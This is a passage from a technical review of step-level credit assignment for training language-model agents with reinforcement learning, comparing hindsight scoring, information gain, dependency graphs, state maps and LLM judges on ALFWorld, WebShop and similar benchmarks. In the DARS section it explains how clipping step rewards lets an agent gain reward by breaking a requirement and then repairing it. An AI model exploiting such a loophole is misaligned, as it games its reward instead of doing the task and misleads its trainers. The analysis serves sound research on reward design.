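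A more direct test removes the score computed without the outcome and weights actions by the hindsight score alone. This lowers WebShop success from 79.4% to 75.8%. The drop supports scoring each action both with and without the outcome, although RELACE's results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

### Whether the prompted model gives the right probability

The theory defines h as the share of the policy's own successes in which it took the action. A model prompted with the outcome instead gives the probability that it writes that action, which need not equal that share.

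In the worked example, the policy takes the action in 20 of 100 attempts, and 30 attempts succeed. Suppose the prompted model gives the action a probability of 0.80 instead of the true 0.50. The action would then appear in 24 of the 30 successful attempts, although the policy took it only 20 times. The implied success rate is 0.30 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 120%.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. Suppose the policy looks at the shelf in 20% of all attempts and in 20% of successful ones, so looking makes no difference. If the prompt mentions a cloth on the shelf, looking there may seem more natural, and the model may estimate that it happens in 40% of successful attempts. The formula then gives a success rate of 60% and an advantage of +0.30, so a useless action gets credit for causing success only because the prompt made it seem more plausible.

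Searches are open to the opposite error. If the outcome reveals that the cloth came from drawer B, a prompted model is likely to assign a low probability to opening drawer A. Yet opening drawer A slightly raised the policy's chance of success, so the correct ratio is above 1. Tan and colleagues found something similar in ALFWorld, where the model readily identified cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the walking or opening steps that the cleaning depended on. To correct this, they average each step's credit with that of the next step. This raised the larger model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the smaller one's only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

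Knowing the outcome should, on average, make it easier to guess which action the policy took. In the worked example, if only two actions are possible, the average probability of the action taken rises from 0.68 without the outcome to 0.76 with it. RELACE's training records for its WebShop run show the opposite. The average score was 0.921 without the outcome and 0.279 with it over the first 50 rounds, and 0.924 and 0.687 over the last 50 of the 200 rounds. Adjusting for action length complicates the comparison, but it is unlikely to explain such large drops.

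One possible reason is that RELACE's hindsight prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final page or observation. If the final observation is only that the cloth is on the shelf, the new instruction doesn't require the cloth to be clean. Putting the dirty cloth on the shelf would satisfy it sooner, so washing may become less likely once the outcome is in the prompt, even though the original task required it. Dividing by the mean ratio wouldn't correct a drop specific to washing, because it cancels only drops that affect all steps equally.

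Chakrabarti and Indurthi call their scores proxies for the probabilities in the theory and say that their examples illustrate the method "rather than establish causal attribution". Zhang's survey likewise treats probability ratios in general as predictions until someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions. Anyone auditing hindsight scores therefore needs replays to compare them with.

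GraphHCA is evidence that good training results don't depend on prompting. It pools a group's attempts into a map of states and calculates each state's chance of success from how often the attempts moved from one state to another. It applies a 5% discount per step, so an action that leads to a detour scores lower. Ignoring that discount, washing the cloth while drawer A is closed raises the pooled chance of success in the four cloth attempts from ⅓ to ½. The washing therefore gets a ratio of 1.5 in both the second attempt, which succeeded, and the fourth, which failed. GiGPO scored those two washings +0.75 and −0.25.

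Pooling doesn't remove the effect of luck, however. Opening drawer A still gets a ratio of 2 because the only attempt that opened it succeeded. The calculation takes about 0.14 seconds per training round, whereas hindsight scoring took about 8% of training time for both HCAPO and RELACE. GraphHCA instead depends on recurring states, as GiGPO does.

### How much a search raised the probability of the answer

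For questions with a known answer, a trainer can score the answer instead of the action. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, train agents that search the web over several turns. After an attempt, they take the record up to each turn, add a fixed sentence saying that there is now enough information, and calculate the policy's probability of writing the reference answer next. Each search earns the change:

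reward for a turn = log P(answer after the turn) − log P(answer before the turn)

The log probability is an average over the answer's tokens. The agent doesn't see the answer while it searches. The trainer can score all the turns at once by attaching several copies of the answer to the finished record and letting each copy draw only on the turns before it. This adds negligible computation.

Suppose the question is where a museum's founder was born, and the policy gives the right city a probability of 0.10 before it searches. For simplicity, the city's name is a single token.

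| Search | Finding | P(answer) afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founder's name | 0.20 | log(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.69 |
| 2 | A page that doesn't mention a birthplace | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | A biography that names the city | 0.90 | log(0.90 ÷ 0.20) = 1.50 |

The first search earns something although it doesn't settle the question, whereas *TACO*'s before-and-after check of the answer would probably give it 0.

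To turn these rewards into the credit it uses in training, IGPO normalises them across the group and then adds each turn's later rewards to its own, since an early search may make a later one possible. If the whole group had the same mean and spread as this attempt, the normalised rewards would be −0.06, −1.19 and +1.25, and the totals would be 0.00, 0.06 and 1.25. The search that found the founder's name would get slightly less credit than the useless one after it, because its own reward is slightly below average and so becomes negative when normalised. IGPO also adds the attempt's normalised outcome reward to every turn, which doesn't change how the turns rank.

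On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO averaged 60.2 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer, compared with 51.9 for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 32.3 to 48.9. The larger model gained 14.4 points on 2Wiki and 10.1 on HotpotQA, which both require linking several facts, but only 6.1 and 3.6 on two sets of simpler questions. This pattern is consistent with the method helping to distribute credit among several searches.

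Unlike the hindsight weights, information gain can reward a useful search in an attempt that ends with a wrong answer. This may be why it helps the smaller model more, since groups in which every attempt fails give GRPO nothing to learn from. The outcome still matters, because with information gain alone the two models averaged only 53.5 and 34.6. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) tested different weights for a similar reward. Accuracy rose from 29.9% without the reward to 34.6% at a weight of 0.6, but was only 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0.

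The answer's probability can rise after a search simply because adding any document makes the prompt longer and changes its structure. *IG-Search* (2026) therefore compares the returned documents with random ones. A low score is still ambiguous, because a small gain can mean either that the passage added little or that the model already knew the answer (*Dr. Free*, 2026). If the answer already has a probability of 0.95, a search that confirms it can earn at most log(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.05, even if checking was sensible.

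Information gain rewards a search that rules something out only if the right answer becomes more likely as a result. If four cities are equally likely and a search eliminates one of the wrong ones, the right city's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the search earns 0.29. If the search shows only that a particular website doesn't give the birthplace, no city becomes more likely and the search earns 0. This is like opening the empty drawer A. The agent knows not to look there again, which may help it find the answer later, but it is no more likely to be right if it has to answer now.

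*InfoPO*, a method for agents that ask users for missing details, rewards feedback that changes the agent's later actions. An unsuccessful search could therefore earn credit for changing what the agent does next, although the new actions may be no better.

IGPO also needs a reference answer, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. It works best with short answers, such as a city's name. *IG-Search* averages over several accepted wordings where they exist, but no list of wordings could cover every good report or working program. Household tasks usually have no answer to score, since success depends on the state of the house rather than on what the agent writes.

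## Tracing back from the final action

Even without a reference answer, a scorer can trace back from the final action that solved the task to the earlier steps it relied on, then to the steps those relied on, and so on. These links form a dependency graph, and a step gets credit only if a path leads from it to the final action.

In the cloth trajectory, putting the cloth on the shelf (step 6) relied on washing it (step 5) and taking it (step 3). Washing the cloth also relied on taking it, and taking it relied on opening drawer B (step 2). Nothing relied on opening drawer A (step 1) or looking at the shelf (step 4), so the trace doesn't reach them.

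The agent may have opened drawer B only because it found drawer A empty, and this graph may lack that link. Checking drawer A gave the agent a reason to open drawer B rather than an object to use, so the removal test misses the link too.

### Distance from the end

The simplest way to work backward needs no graph. It multiplies the outcome reward by a discount factor γ for each step that remains:

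credit for step t = γ^(T − t) × outcome reward

Here T is the last step. With γ = 0.9, the six steps of the cloth trajectory receive scores of 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. The rule gives later steps higher scores regardless of how useful they were. Looking at the shelf scores higher (0.81) than finding the cloth (0.66) or taking it (0.73) only because it came later. If the agent had looked at the shelf first, that step would have scored 0.59.

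*Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with other signals. Its agent answers questions about a database by running trial SQL queries, then submitting a final one. The discount is mild (γ = 0.98), so the first of six steps still gets 90% of the reward. Most of the difference between steps in the same attempt therefore comes from a second score. A trial query scores 0 if it fails or repeats an earlier one. Otherwise it scores 1 plus the share of the correct answer's cells that appear in its result.

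A query that only explores, such as one that checks how a column spells country names, may return none of the answer. To give such queries more credit, Dai and colleagues average each query's own score with the value of the next query. If the spelling check scores 1 and the next query returns the whole answer and scores 2, the check's value rises to 1.5. But the next query may not have used the check's result. A failed query in the same position would rise from 0 to 1, so the averaging also rewards queries just for coming before a successful one.

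With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 81.4% across several database benchmarks, compared with 78.2% for GRPO and 80.1% for GiGPO. Its lead over GRPO was 2.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Because these results are for the combined method, they provide little evidence about the effect of the discount alone.

### Passing credit back along the links

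*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an actual graph. Its method, RECAP, works on written solutions to mathematics problems, not on agents acting in an environment. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each solution without seeing the correct answer and labels the links between steps. A "support" link means the later step requires the earlier one, a "context" link means the earlier step helps but isn't required, and a "restate" link means the later step only repeats the earlier one.

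The final answer starts with a credit of 1. Each step then divides its credit among the steps it relied on, in proportion to the link weights. Support links have the most weight, context links have less, and restate links have none. Because each step divides a fixed amount, adding links doesn't increase the total credit.

The table applies this rule to the cloth trajectory, treating step 6 as the answer and every link as support. Each of the last three columns changes one link.

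| Step | Graph as drawn | Link from washing to placing omitted | Link from drawer A to drawer B added | Link from looking to washing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open drawer A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Open drawer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| 3. Take the cloth | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| 4. Look at the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 5. Wash the cloth | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 6. Put the cloth on the shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

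Omitting one link removes all credit for washing, and adding one link raises opening drawer A from no credit to full credit. This happens because opening drawer B has no other step to pass its credit to. Labelling the added link "context" wouldn't help, since a step's only link passes on all of its credit regardless of the link's weight.

Washing gets only ½ even in the correct graph, because placing the cloth also relied directly on taking it. An annotator might reasonably leave out that direct link, since washing already relies on taking, and washing would then get 1.

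A step can support the whole solution and still be wrong, so RECAP also measures how much each step changed the probability of the correct answer, as the information-gain methods do. In successful attempts, steps that raised this probability get more credit. In failed attempts, they get less of the blame. The result adjusts the GRPO advantage:

step advantage = (0.7 + 0.3 × step's score ÷ average score in the attempt) × GRPO advantage

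The weight of 0.3 comes from Zhou and colleagues' tests of RECAP's components. At this weight, a step that nothing relied on keeps 70% of its attempt's advantage, so training still reinforces such steps in successful attempts, but less than other steps.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP solved more problems than GRPO on all four benchmarks (by 2.0 to 3.7 points) and wrote 8% to 31% fewer tokens. With a second model, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, it was 2.0 to 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO, but its solutions were 1% to 16% longer. The table shows what each part contributed for the first model, averaged over all the test problems:

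| Training method | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 |
| RECAP | 81.9% | 352 |
| RECAP without the change in answer probability | 81.3% | 370 |
| RECAP without the graph | 78.3% | 459 |
| RECAP with graph credits shuffled among the steps | 79.1% | 340 |

Shuffling the credits among the steps shortened solutions as much as placing them correctly did, so shorter solutions alone don't show that a method has found the useless steps. But accuracy fell back to GRPO's level with shuffled credits, so the graph's links did matter for accuracy.

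### Tracking what the task requires

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DARS, a method that links the task's requirements instead of the agent's steps. A task like the cloth one becomes a chain of four requirements: locate the object, pick it up, treat it (here, wash it) and place it. After an attempt, a language model marks which requirements each step verified, broke or repaired. A repair only cancels the earlier mistake, and the requirement doesn't count again until a step verifies it.

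A fixed formula then turns the marks into rewards. Progress is the average score over all requirements. An unmet or broken requirement scores 0, and a verified one scores 1 unless it depends on a broken requirement. If it does, it scores e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken requirement and λ is usually 1. With λ at 1, a verified requirement directly below a broken one scores 0.37, and one two links below scores 0.14. A step's reward is the change in progress.

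In the successful cloth trajectory, steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 each receive ¼, while opening drawer A and looking at the shelf each receive 0. In the third attempt, the agent puts the cloth on the shelf without washing it. If the model marks washing as broken and placing as verified, that last step receives 0.37 × ¼ ≈ 0.09 instead of ¼.

In the fourth attempt, which also fails, finding, taking and washing the cloth still earn ¼ each. Putting it back in the drawer earns 0 rather than a penalty because the agent had never placed the cloth correctly, so it had no progress to lose. DARS relies on its trainer (GiGPO on ALFWorld) to expose that mistake.

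Requirements can also be independent. Chen and colleagues give a shopping example in which size and scent depend on the type of product, but price doesn't. Suppose an agent has met all four requirements for a lotion and then switches to a body wash. The product type now counts 0, size and scent count 0.37 each, and price still counts 1. Progress drops from 1 to 0.43 and recovers when the agent reselects the lotion.

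The rewards add up to the final progress, so an agent can't gain reward by breaking something and repairing it. But most DARS runs limit each step's reward to between −0.3 and +0.3, which removes this protection. The agent then loses only 0.3 for switching to body wash, instead of 0.57. If it repairs the mistake in one step and verifies the product type again in the next, it gets 0.30 and 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25 over the three steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit breaks the guarantee.

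The distance rule has its own flaw because it can give a small reward for a second mistake. If all four links of the cloth chain are verified and the first breaks, progress is about 0.14. If the third then breaks too, progress rises to about 0.18, because placing is now directly below a broken requirement instead of three links away.

On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DARS for 500 rounds completed 96.9% of new tasks, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO in the same set-up. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GiGPO had reached about 90% earlier before slipping back. With 7 billion parameters, DARS scored 98.6% and GiGPO 98.1%, so there was little left to gain. In the smaller model's runs, the annotator read only failed attempts, so the improvement can't have come from spotting idle steps in successful ones. It presumably came from crediting sound steps in the failures.

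DARS performed better when it reduced credit for work that rests on a mistake. In shorter runs of 200 rounds, it reached 92.0% with this rule and 86.0% without it, while GiGPO reached 88.7%. In a separate comparison, giving such work no credit at all yielded 84.2%, compared with 94.3% for a mild reduction (λ = 0.5).

On search questions, agents trained only on the reward for progress through the graph eventually kept searching without ever answering. DARS beat GiGPO (41.6% against 39.5% on new questions) only after Chen and colleagues added a reward for committing to an answer.

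### Merging all attempts into one map

Cheng and colleagues' GraphGPO needs no annotator because it builds its graph from the attempts. Each state is a point, and each action is a link from one state to the next. Attempts that reach the same state share a point. GraphGPO then works backward from success to find the shortest known route from every state. It counts a state with no known route as one step farther from success than the farthest state that has one.

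An action scores higher the fewer steps remain after it:

score before comparison = success reward × ω^(steps to success, including this action)

The constant ω is 0.1 on ALFWorld. GraphGPO then compares the actions taken from each state as GiGPO does, dividing by the standard deviation. On the four cloth attempts, counting every visit to a state, this gives:

| State | Action | Steps to success | Step score |
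|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open drawer B | 4 | +0.58 |
| Start | Open drawer A | 5 | −1.73 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Wash it | 2 | +1.00 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Look at the shelf | 3 | −0.89 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Put it on the shelf | No known route (6) | −1.10 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A open | Wash it | 2 | +1.00 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A open | Look at the shelf | 3 | −1.00 |
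| Holding clean cloth, drawer A closed | Put it on the shelf | 1 | +1.00 |
| Holding clean cloth, drawer A closed | Put it back in the drawer | No known route (6) | −1.00 |

Washing the cloth gets the same score in the failed fourth attempt as in the successful second one. GraphGPO then adds each attempt's GRPO advantage to the scores of its steps, so the fourth attempt's washing ends at 0 instead of −1. In the first attempt, looking at the shelf also ends at 0 and opening drawer A ends at −0.73, whereas GRPO gave both +1. But because ω is small, looking at the shelf, which is harmless, scores almost as badly as shelving a dirty cloth.

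Opening drawer A scores badly only because other attempts went straight to drawer B. If every attempt had opened drawer A first, there would have been nothing to compare it with. GraphGPO also needs only one successful route from a state, so the state can look close to success even if the policy nearly always fails from there. GraphHCA instead uses a chance of success that depends on how often the attempts took each route. Cheng and colleagues' proofs assume that the same action always has the same effect. When effects vary, one lucky result can create a short route that the agent can't rely on.

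The earlier figures of 65.3% idle steps in successful attempts and 22.0% useful steps in failed ones come from counting the steps that made progress, but Cheng and colleagues describe progress only as advancing the task. A natural rule would be to count a step as progress only if it shortens the route to success on the map. By that rule, two of the ten steps in the successful cloth attempts are idle, and five of the eight in the failed ones are useful.

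| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

The largest gain over GiGPO was in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where every move has a fixed effect and many routes cross. Building and using the map took about 0.13 seconds per round, while running the attempts took more than 200 seconds.

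*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds almost the same map but gives each state a value that falls with distance from success, and scores an action by the change in value it produces. Actions taken from the same state share a starting value, which cancels out when they are compared. The resulting ranking is the same as GraphGPO's, except that states with no known route to success have a value of 0.

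*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses repetition differently, giving each step that several attempts share the average of those attempts' GRPO advantages. Steps that only one attempt took keep their original advantage. The reasoning is that only a step the attempts don't share could explain why some succeeded and others failed.

Averaging doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones in the cloth attempts. Three attempts begin by opening drawer B and taking the cloth, and their advantages are +1, −1 and −1, so both steps get −0.33. Opening drawer A is distinctive and keeps its +1. The total credit for opening drawer B across the three attempts is −1 with or without averaging. Averaging mainly changes the credit for the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action, which would otherwise get +1 in a successful attempt and −1 in a failed one, even when the reasoning was similar.

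SALT still improved on GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 81.8% to 85.2% on ALFWorld and from 72.2% to 74.7% on WebShop. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and computer apps, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 61.5% to 66.2% on the standard tasks. But with only four attempts per task, SALT did slightly worse than GRPO on ALFWorld, probably because the attempts overlapped too little.

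### Who draws the links, and what a wrong one does

| Method | What the graph connects | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Steps of one solution | A language model labels each link |
| DARS | Requirements of the task | Rules for each kind of task set the links, and a language model lists the requirements and marks the steps |
| GraphGPO, RewardFlow | States from all attempts | Software merges matching states |
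| SALT | Steps from all attempts | Software merges steps with matching recent histories |

Bad labels can make RECAP perform worse than plain GRPO, which uses no graph. Zhou and colleagues compared two annotators' labels with the majority label from three stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the majority on 77.0% of possible links, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 41.9%. Training on Qwen's labels gave lower accuracy than training on Haiku's on all four benchmarks, and fell below plain GRPO on three. They did not tune the settings for either annotator, so the comparison with GRPO is approximate.

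In DARS, Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of invented links by replacing the WebShop graph with a single chain that followed the order of events, so that one error reduced the credit for everything after it. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. Rules for each kind of task prevent this mistake, but the annotations can still be wrong. Reviewers checked 54 of them, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and found 63% correct, 22% with a minor error and 15% with a major one. A typical major error credited the agent for seeing an object but not for picking it up.

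When GraphGPO mistakes two different states for the same one, it in effect adds a link between them that doesn't exist. Suppose the description of a state left out whether the cloth was clean. GraphGPO would then treat holding a dirty cloth and holding a clean one as the same state, one step from success. Washing the cloth would appear to make no progress and would score below putting it on the shelf. Cheng and colleagues found that ALFWorld's observations were incomplete, so they added the agent's location and what it was holding, including whether the object was clean. GRPO and GiGPO also did better with this information.

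The method loses a link when it fails to recognize that two states are the same. When Cheng and colleagues inserted random advertisements into WebShop pages, identical states began to look different, and the success rate fell from 78.7% to 74.2% in the noisiest version. Treating states as the same when their numerical representations were at least 95% similar raised the success rate to 78.3%.

Li and colleagues measured both errors by changing how much recent history had to match. When only the latest action and observation had to match, SALT merged too many different steps and did worse than GRPO. Requiring two or three action-observation pairs to match improved its performance, but requiring five left so few matches that its advantage over GRPO nearly disappeared.

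## Asking a model to judge each step

RECAP and DARS use a language model to mark links or requirements, then calculate the scores with a formula. A trainer can instead ask a model to score each step directly. Such a judge needs no restarts, recurring states or reference answer, and it can score failed attempts as well as successful ones. The meaning of its scores depends on how much of the attempt it reads, what the trainer asks, and which answers it can give.

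Liu and colleagues varied the first two of these. Their judges included three set-ups of general language models and three decision models, which are fast and cheap to run because they answer with a choice or a probability instead of written text. Most of their detailed results come from a decision model called JEV.

### How much of the attempt the judge reads

In the prefix view, the judge reads the attempt up to the action in question, but not the observation that follows it. In the hindsight view, it reads the whole attempt. Liu and colleagues removed the success labels and the agent's private reasoning from both views.

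One of their examples is an ALFWorld attempt to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in the cabinet cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these scores when asked whether each action had helped:

| Step | Action | Prefix | Prefix plus the action's result | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
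| 7 | Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Given only the prefix, JEV scored the mistake at step 6 far above the steps that led to the heating. Adding the result of each action made this worse. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the visible record included the heating, and to 0.76 when it included the whole attempt.

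JEV made the same mistake when it chose the actions itself. It completed 70.8% of tasks that involved placing two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks where it had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an untreated object. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to placing the object immediately and 14.6% to moving toward the treatment. When they removed the placement from the goal, the probability of moving toward the treatment rose to 77.6%. So JEV could identify the right step, but favored an easier part of the goal when the goal included one. Hindsight helps because the record shows what the easier step failed to achieve.

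Making everything visible doesn't improve the scores enough to remove the detour from the mug attempt. Going to the cabinet with the cold mug scored 0.68, putting the mug in scored 0.60, and taking it back out scored 0.50, the same as the necessary trip to the microwave. The removal test would label the three cabinet steps redundant, since without them the agent would carry the mug straight to the microwave. A replay could also check whether the agent had to open the microwave before heating the mug, which can't be determined from a score of 0.76.

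### Whether the task will succeed, or whether the action helped

Liu and colleagues asked each judge two questions. The first was how likely the task was to succeed if the agent took this action and the same policy then continued. The second was whether the action had made a useful contribution, with the added statement that "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful."

They compared the questions in the hindsight view on 462 ALFWorld attempts. JEV's mean scores were:

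| Question | Actions that completed a subgoal | Other actions | Actions with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did this action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

When the judge can see how an attempt ended, its scores for the first question vary little between actions, because all the actions in an attempt share that outcome. Strictly, the question covers everything the policy might have done next, but a judge that can read what the policy actually did has little reason to consider alternatives. On the first question, actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions with no effect in the same attempt, compared with 0.36 higher on the second question.

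In the prefix view, the first question still means the same thing, but its answer is the chance of success rather than the change in that chance. Liu and colleagues used each answer without subtracting the previous step's answer, so an accurate judge would still give a high score to looking at the shelf.

The gap of 0.36 comes from fairly easy cases. An action counted as having no effect only if it left the environment unchanged and either repeated earlier behaviour or produced an error. A first look at the shelf or opening an empty drawer would fall under "other actions", because each reveals something new. The judges often missed even the easy cases. For an attempt with, say, four ineffective actions, Liu and colleagues checked how many were among the judge's four lowest scores. The best of the six judges on this measure missed 51.3% of the ineffective actions. That fits the poor results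 of the models that looked for redundant steps in RedundancyBench.

A different prompt can also change which mistakes a judge makes. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5 on desktop tasks where people had marked key actions as good or bad. With one prompt template, GPT-5 recognised 92.3% of the good actions and 61.6% of the bad ones; with another, it recognised 64.8% and 86.0%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 77.7% to 74.9%, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would miss that the judge had gone from lenient to strict.

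### Training on the four combinations

Liu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by adding JEV's scores to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Once an attempt ended, JEV scored every action in it. JEV was not used after training.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
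| Hindsight, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The combination that best separated the actions also trained the best policy. Its lead was largest on the ALFWorld tasks whose steps have a fixed order, such as heating an object before placing it. The policy completed 86.8% of these, at least 6.9 points more than with any other combination, although JEV itself completed only 14.7%. A judge therefore doesn't have to be good at a task to help train a policy for it. But on tasks where two objects can be handled in either order, so that the judge has no prerequisite to overlook, the prefix view with "will it succeed?" did better (73.6% against 65.3%).

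The result for hindsight with "will it succeed?" is harder to interpret. It falls below outcome-only training on ALFWorld but is well above it on WebShop, and flat scores alone don't explain both. The outcome-only row may be part of the problem, because Liu and colleagues copied it from the GiGPO paper. Published figures for GRPO with this model on ALFWorld range from about 66% to 82%, so a gap of 3.5 points from a copied baseline means little. The copied run may also have allowed more steps per ALFWorld attempt, since GiGPO's released code allows 50 and Liu and colleagues allowed 30. The four JEV rows are safer to compare with one another, but their averages come from evaluating each trained policy three times, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

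A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop when trained with a judge that had hindsight and was asked "did it help?" about each step. The copied baseline scores were 77.6% and 66.1%. The judge cost $22 to $30 per training run of 19,200 attempts.

Liu and colleagues used only one judge, JEV, for training, and no attempt ran longer than 30 actions. They name tasks like software repair, which can take twice as many turns and far more text, as an open question. They also note that hindsight scores arrive too late for a system that must choose or block actions while the agent is still working.

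### Which answers the judge can give

A probability allows finer distinctions, but trainers often prefer a few labels. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes a judge that rates each action on a phone +1 if it is necessary to the task, 0 if it is harmless but useless, and −1 if it is harmful. The judge receives the goal and the whole attempt as input.

Shang and colleagues have the judge label each step's contribution as milestone, useful and efficient, useful but inefficient, exploratory, redundant, or harmful. The judge separately records whether the action worked, and a fixed table converts the two labels into a score between 0 and 1. The method also divides the attempt into stretches that each pursue one subgoal, scores each stretch the same way, and multiplies each step's score by the score of its stretch. An action that scores 0.8 within a stretch that scores 0.4 ends with 0.32.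 This reduces credit for competent work on a pointless subgoal. It also reduces credit for sound steps in a stretch that later failed, an error that step scores were supposed to correct.

On the desktop benchmark, the method recognised 87.8% of the good actions and 73.9% of the bad ones, for an overall accuracy of 81.3%. It outperformed GPT-5 with either template, but still judged about a quarter of the bad actions to be good.

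A third scale divides the task into equal shares. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, built a step-wise reward model for agents that operate phones, computers and websites. One of its five scores, helpfulness, gives each step of a five-step attempt ⅕ if all are correct. A wrong step gets −¼ if four more were needed. (The printed formula reverses the signs.) The training labels for this score come from simulated continuations rather than from a judge. A step counts as correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the right final action.

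The table applies the three scales to the cloth trajectory. The second and third columns show ratings a reasonable judge might give.

| Step | Necessary, useless or harmful | Six labels | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open drawer A | 0 | Exploratory | ⅙ |
| 2. Open drawer B | +1 | Useful and efficient | ⅙ |
| 3. Take the cloth | +1 | Milestone | ⅙ |
| 4. Look at the shelf | 0 | Redundant | ⅙ |
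| 5. Wash the cloth | +1 | Milestone | ⅙ |
| 6. Put the cloth on the shelf | +1 | Milestone | ⅙ |

Equal shares give looking at the shelf as much credit as washing the cloth, because the agent can still succeed after either step. Within every successful attempt, they therefore have the same problem as outcome rewards. A step's share also depends on how many steps split the credit, so taking the cloth earns ⅙ here but ¼ in the four-step success.

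These scores can also understate a mistake. In the fourth cloth attempt, which has five steps, the first four leave success possible and earn ⅕ each. The fifth, putting the clean cloth back in the drawer, ruins the attempt. Only ⅕ of the task remains by then, so this step loses ⅕, the same amount that looking at the shelf earned, even though it lowered the chance of success by 0.95.

Even so, helpfulness was the most useful of the five scores. When Miao and colleagues used the model to guide an agent's search, removing helpfulness lowered the success rate from 35.4% to 33.1% on phone tasks and from 38.2% to 33.9% on web tasks, more than removing any other score. A crude distinction between steps that keep success possible and steps that don't is evidently useful. The other four scores, such as efficiency and relevance to the task, can supply some of the information that equal shares leave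 out.

BlueLM-GUI's scale distinguishes the two doubtful steps from the rest but gives them both the same rating, because it has no value for a sensible search that found nothing. The effect of a 0 in training depends on the other ratings, because the method compares ratings within each attempt. In the cloth trajectory, the four steps rated +1 become +0.71 and the two rated 0 become −1.41. In an attempt with mostly harmful steps, a useless step would be above average and gain credit.

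The report doesn't test these step ratings separately, but it does show that a judge's reliability matters for whole attempts. Success rose from 72.5% to 77.4% when the judge checked a list of conditions that all had to hold, each tied to a particular screen, instead of giving one overall verdict, and ran five times instead of once.

### Step credit from an untrained judge

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the boldest case for judges in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, which also appears under the title *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*. They use JEV as supplied, without step labels or further training. JEV receives the task, a log of the whole attempt and a final line reporting success or failure. It returns, for each step, the probability that it made progress.

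The question for ALFWorld includes criteria for judging a step. A step is useful if it goes to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, picks up such an object, takes it where it has to go, or uses the right appliance on it. A step is not useful if nothing happens, if it repeats an earlier step, or if it returns to a searched place without a reason. The question for WebShop has its own text.

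The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy before and after adding the judge's scores to three training methods:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

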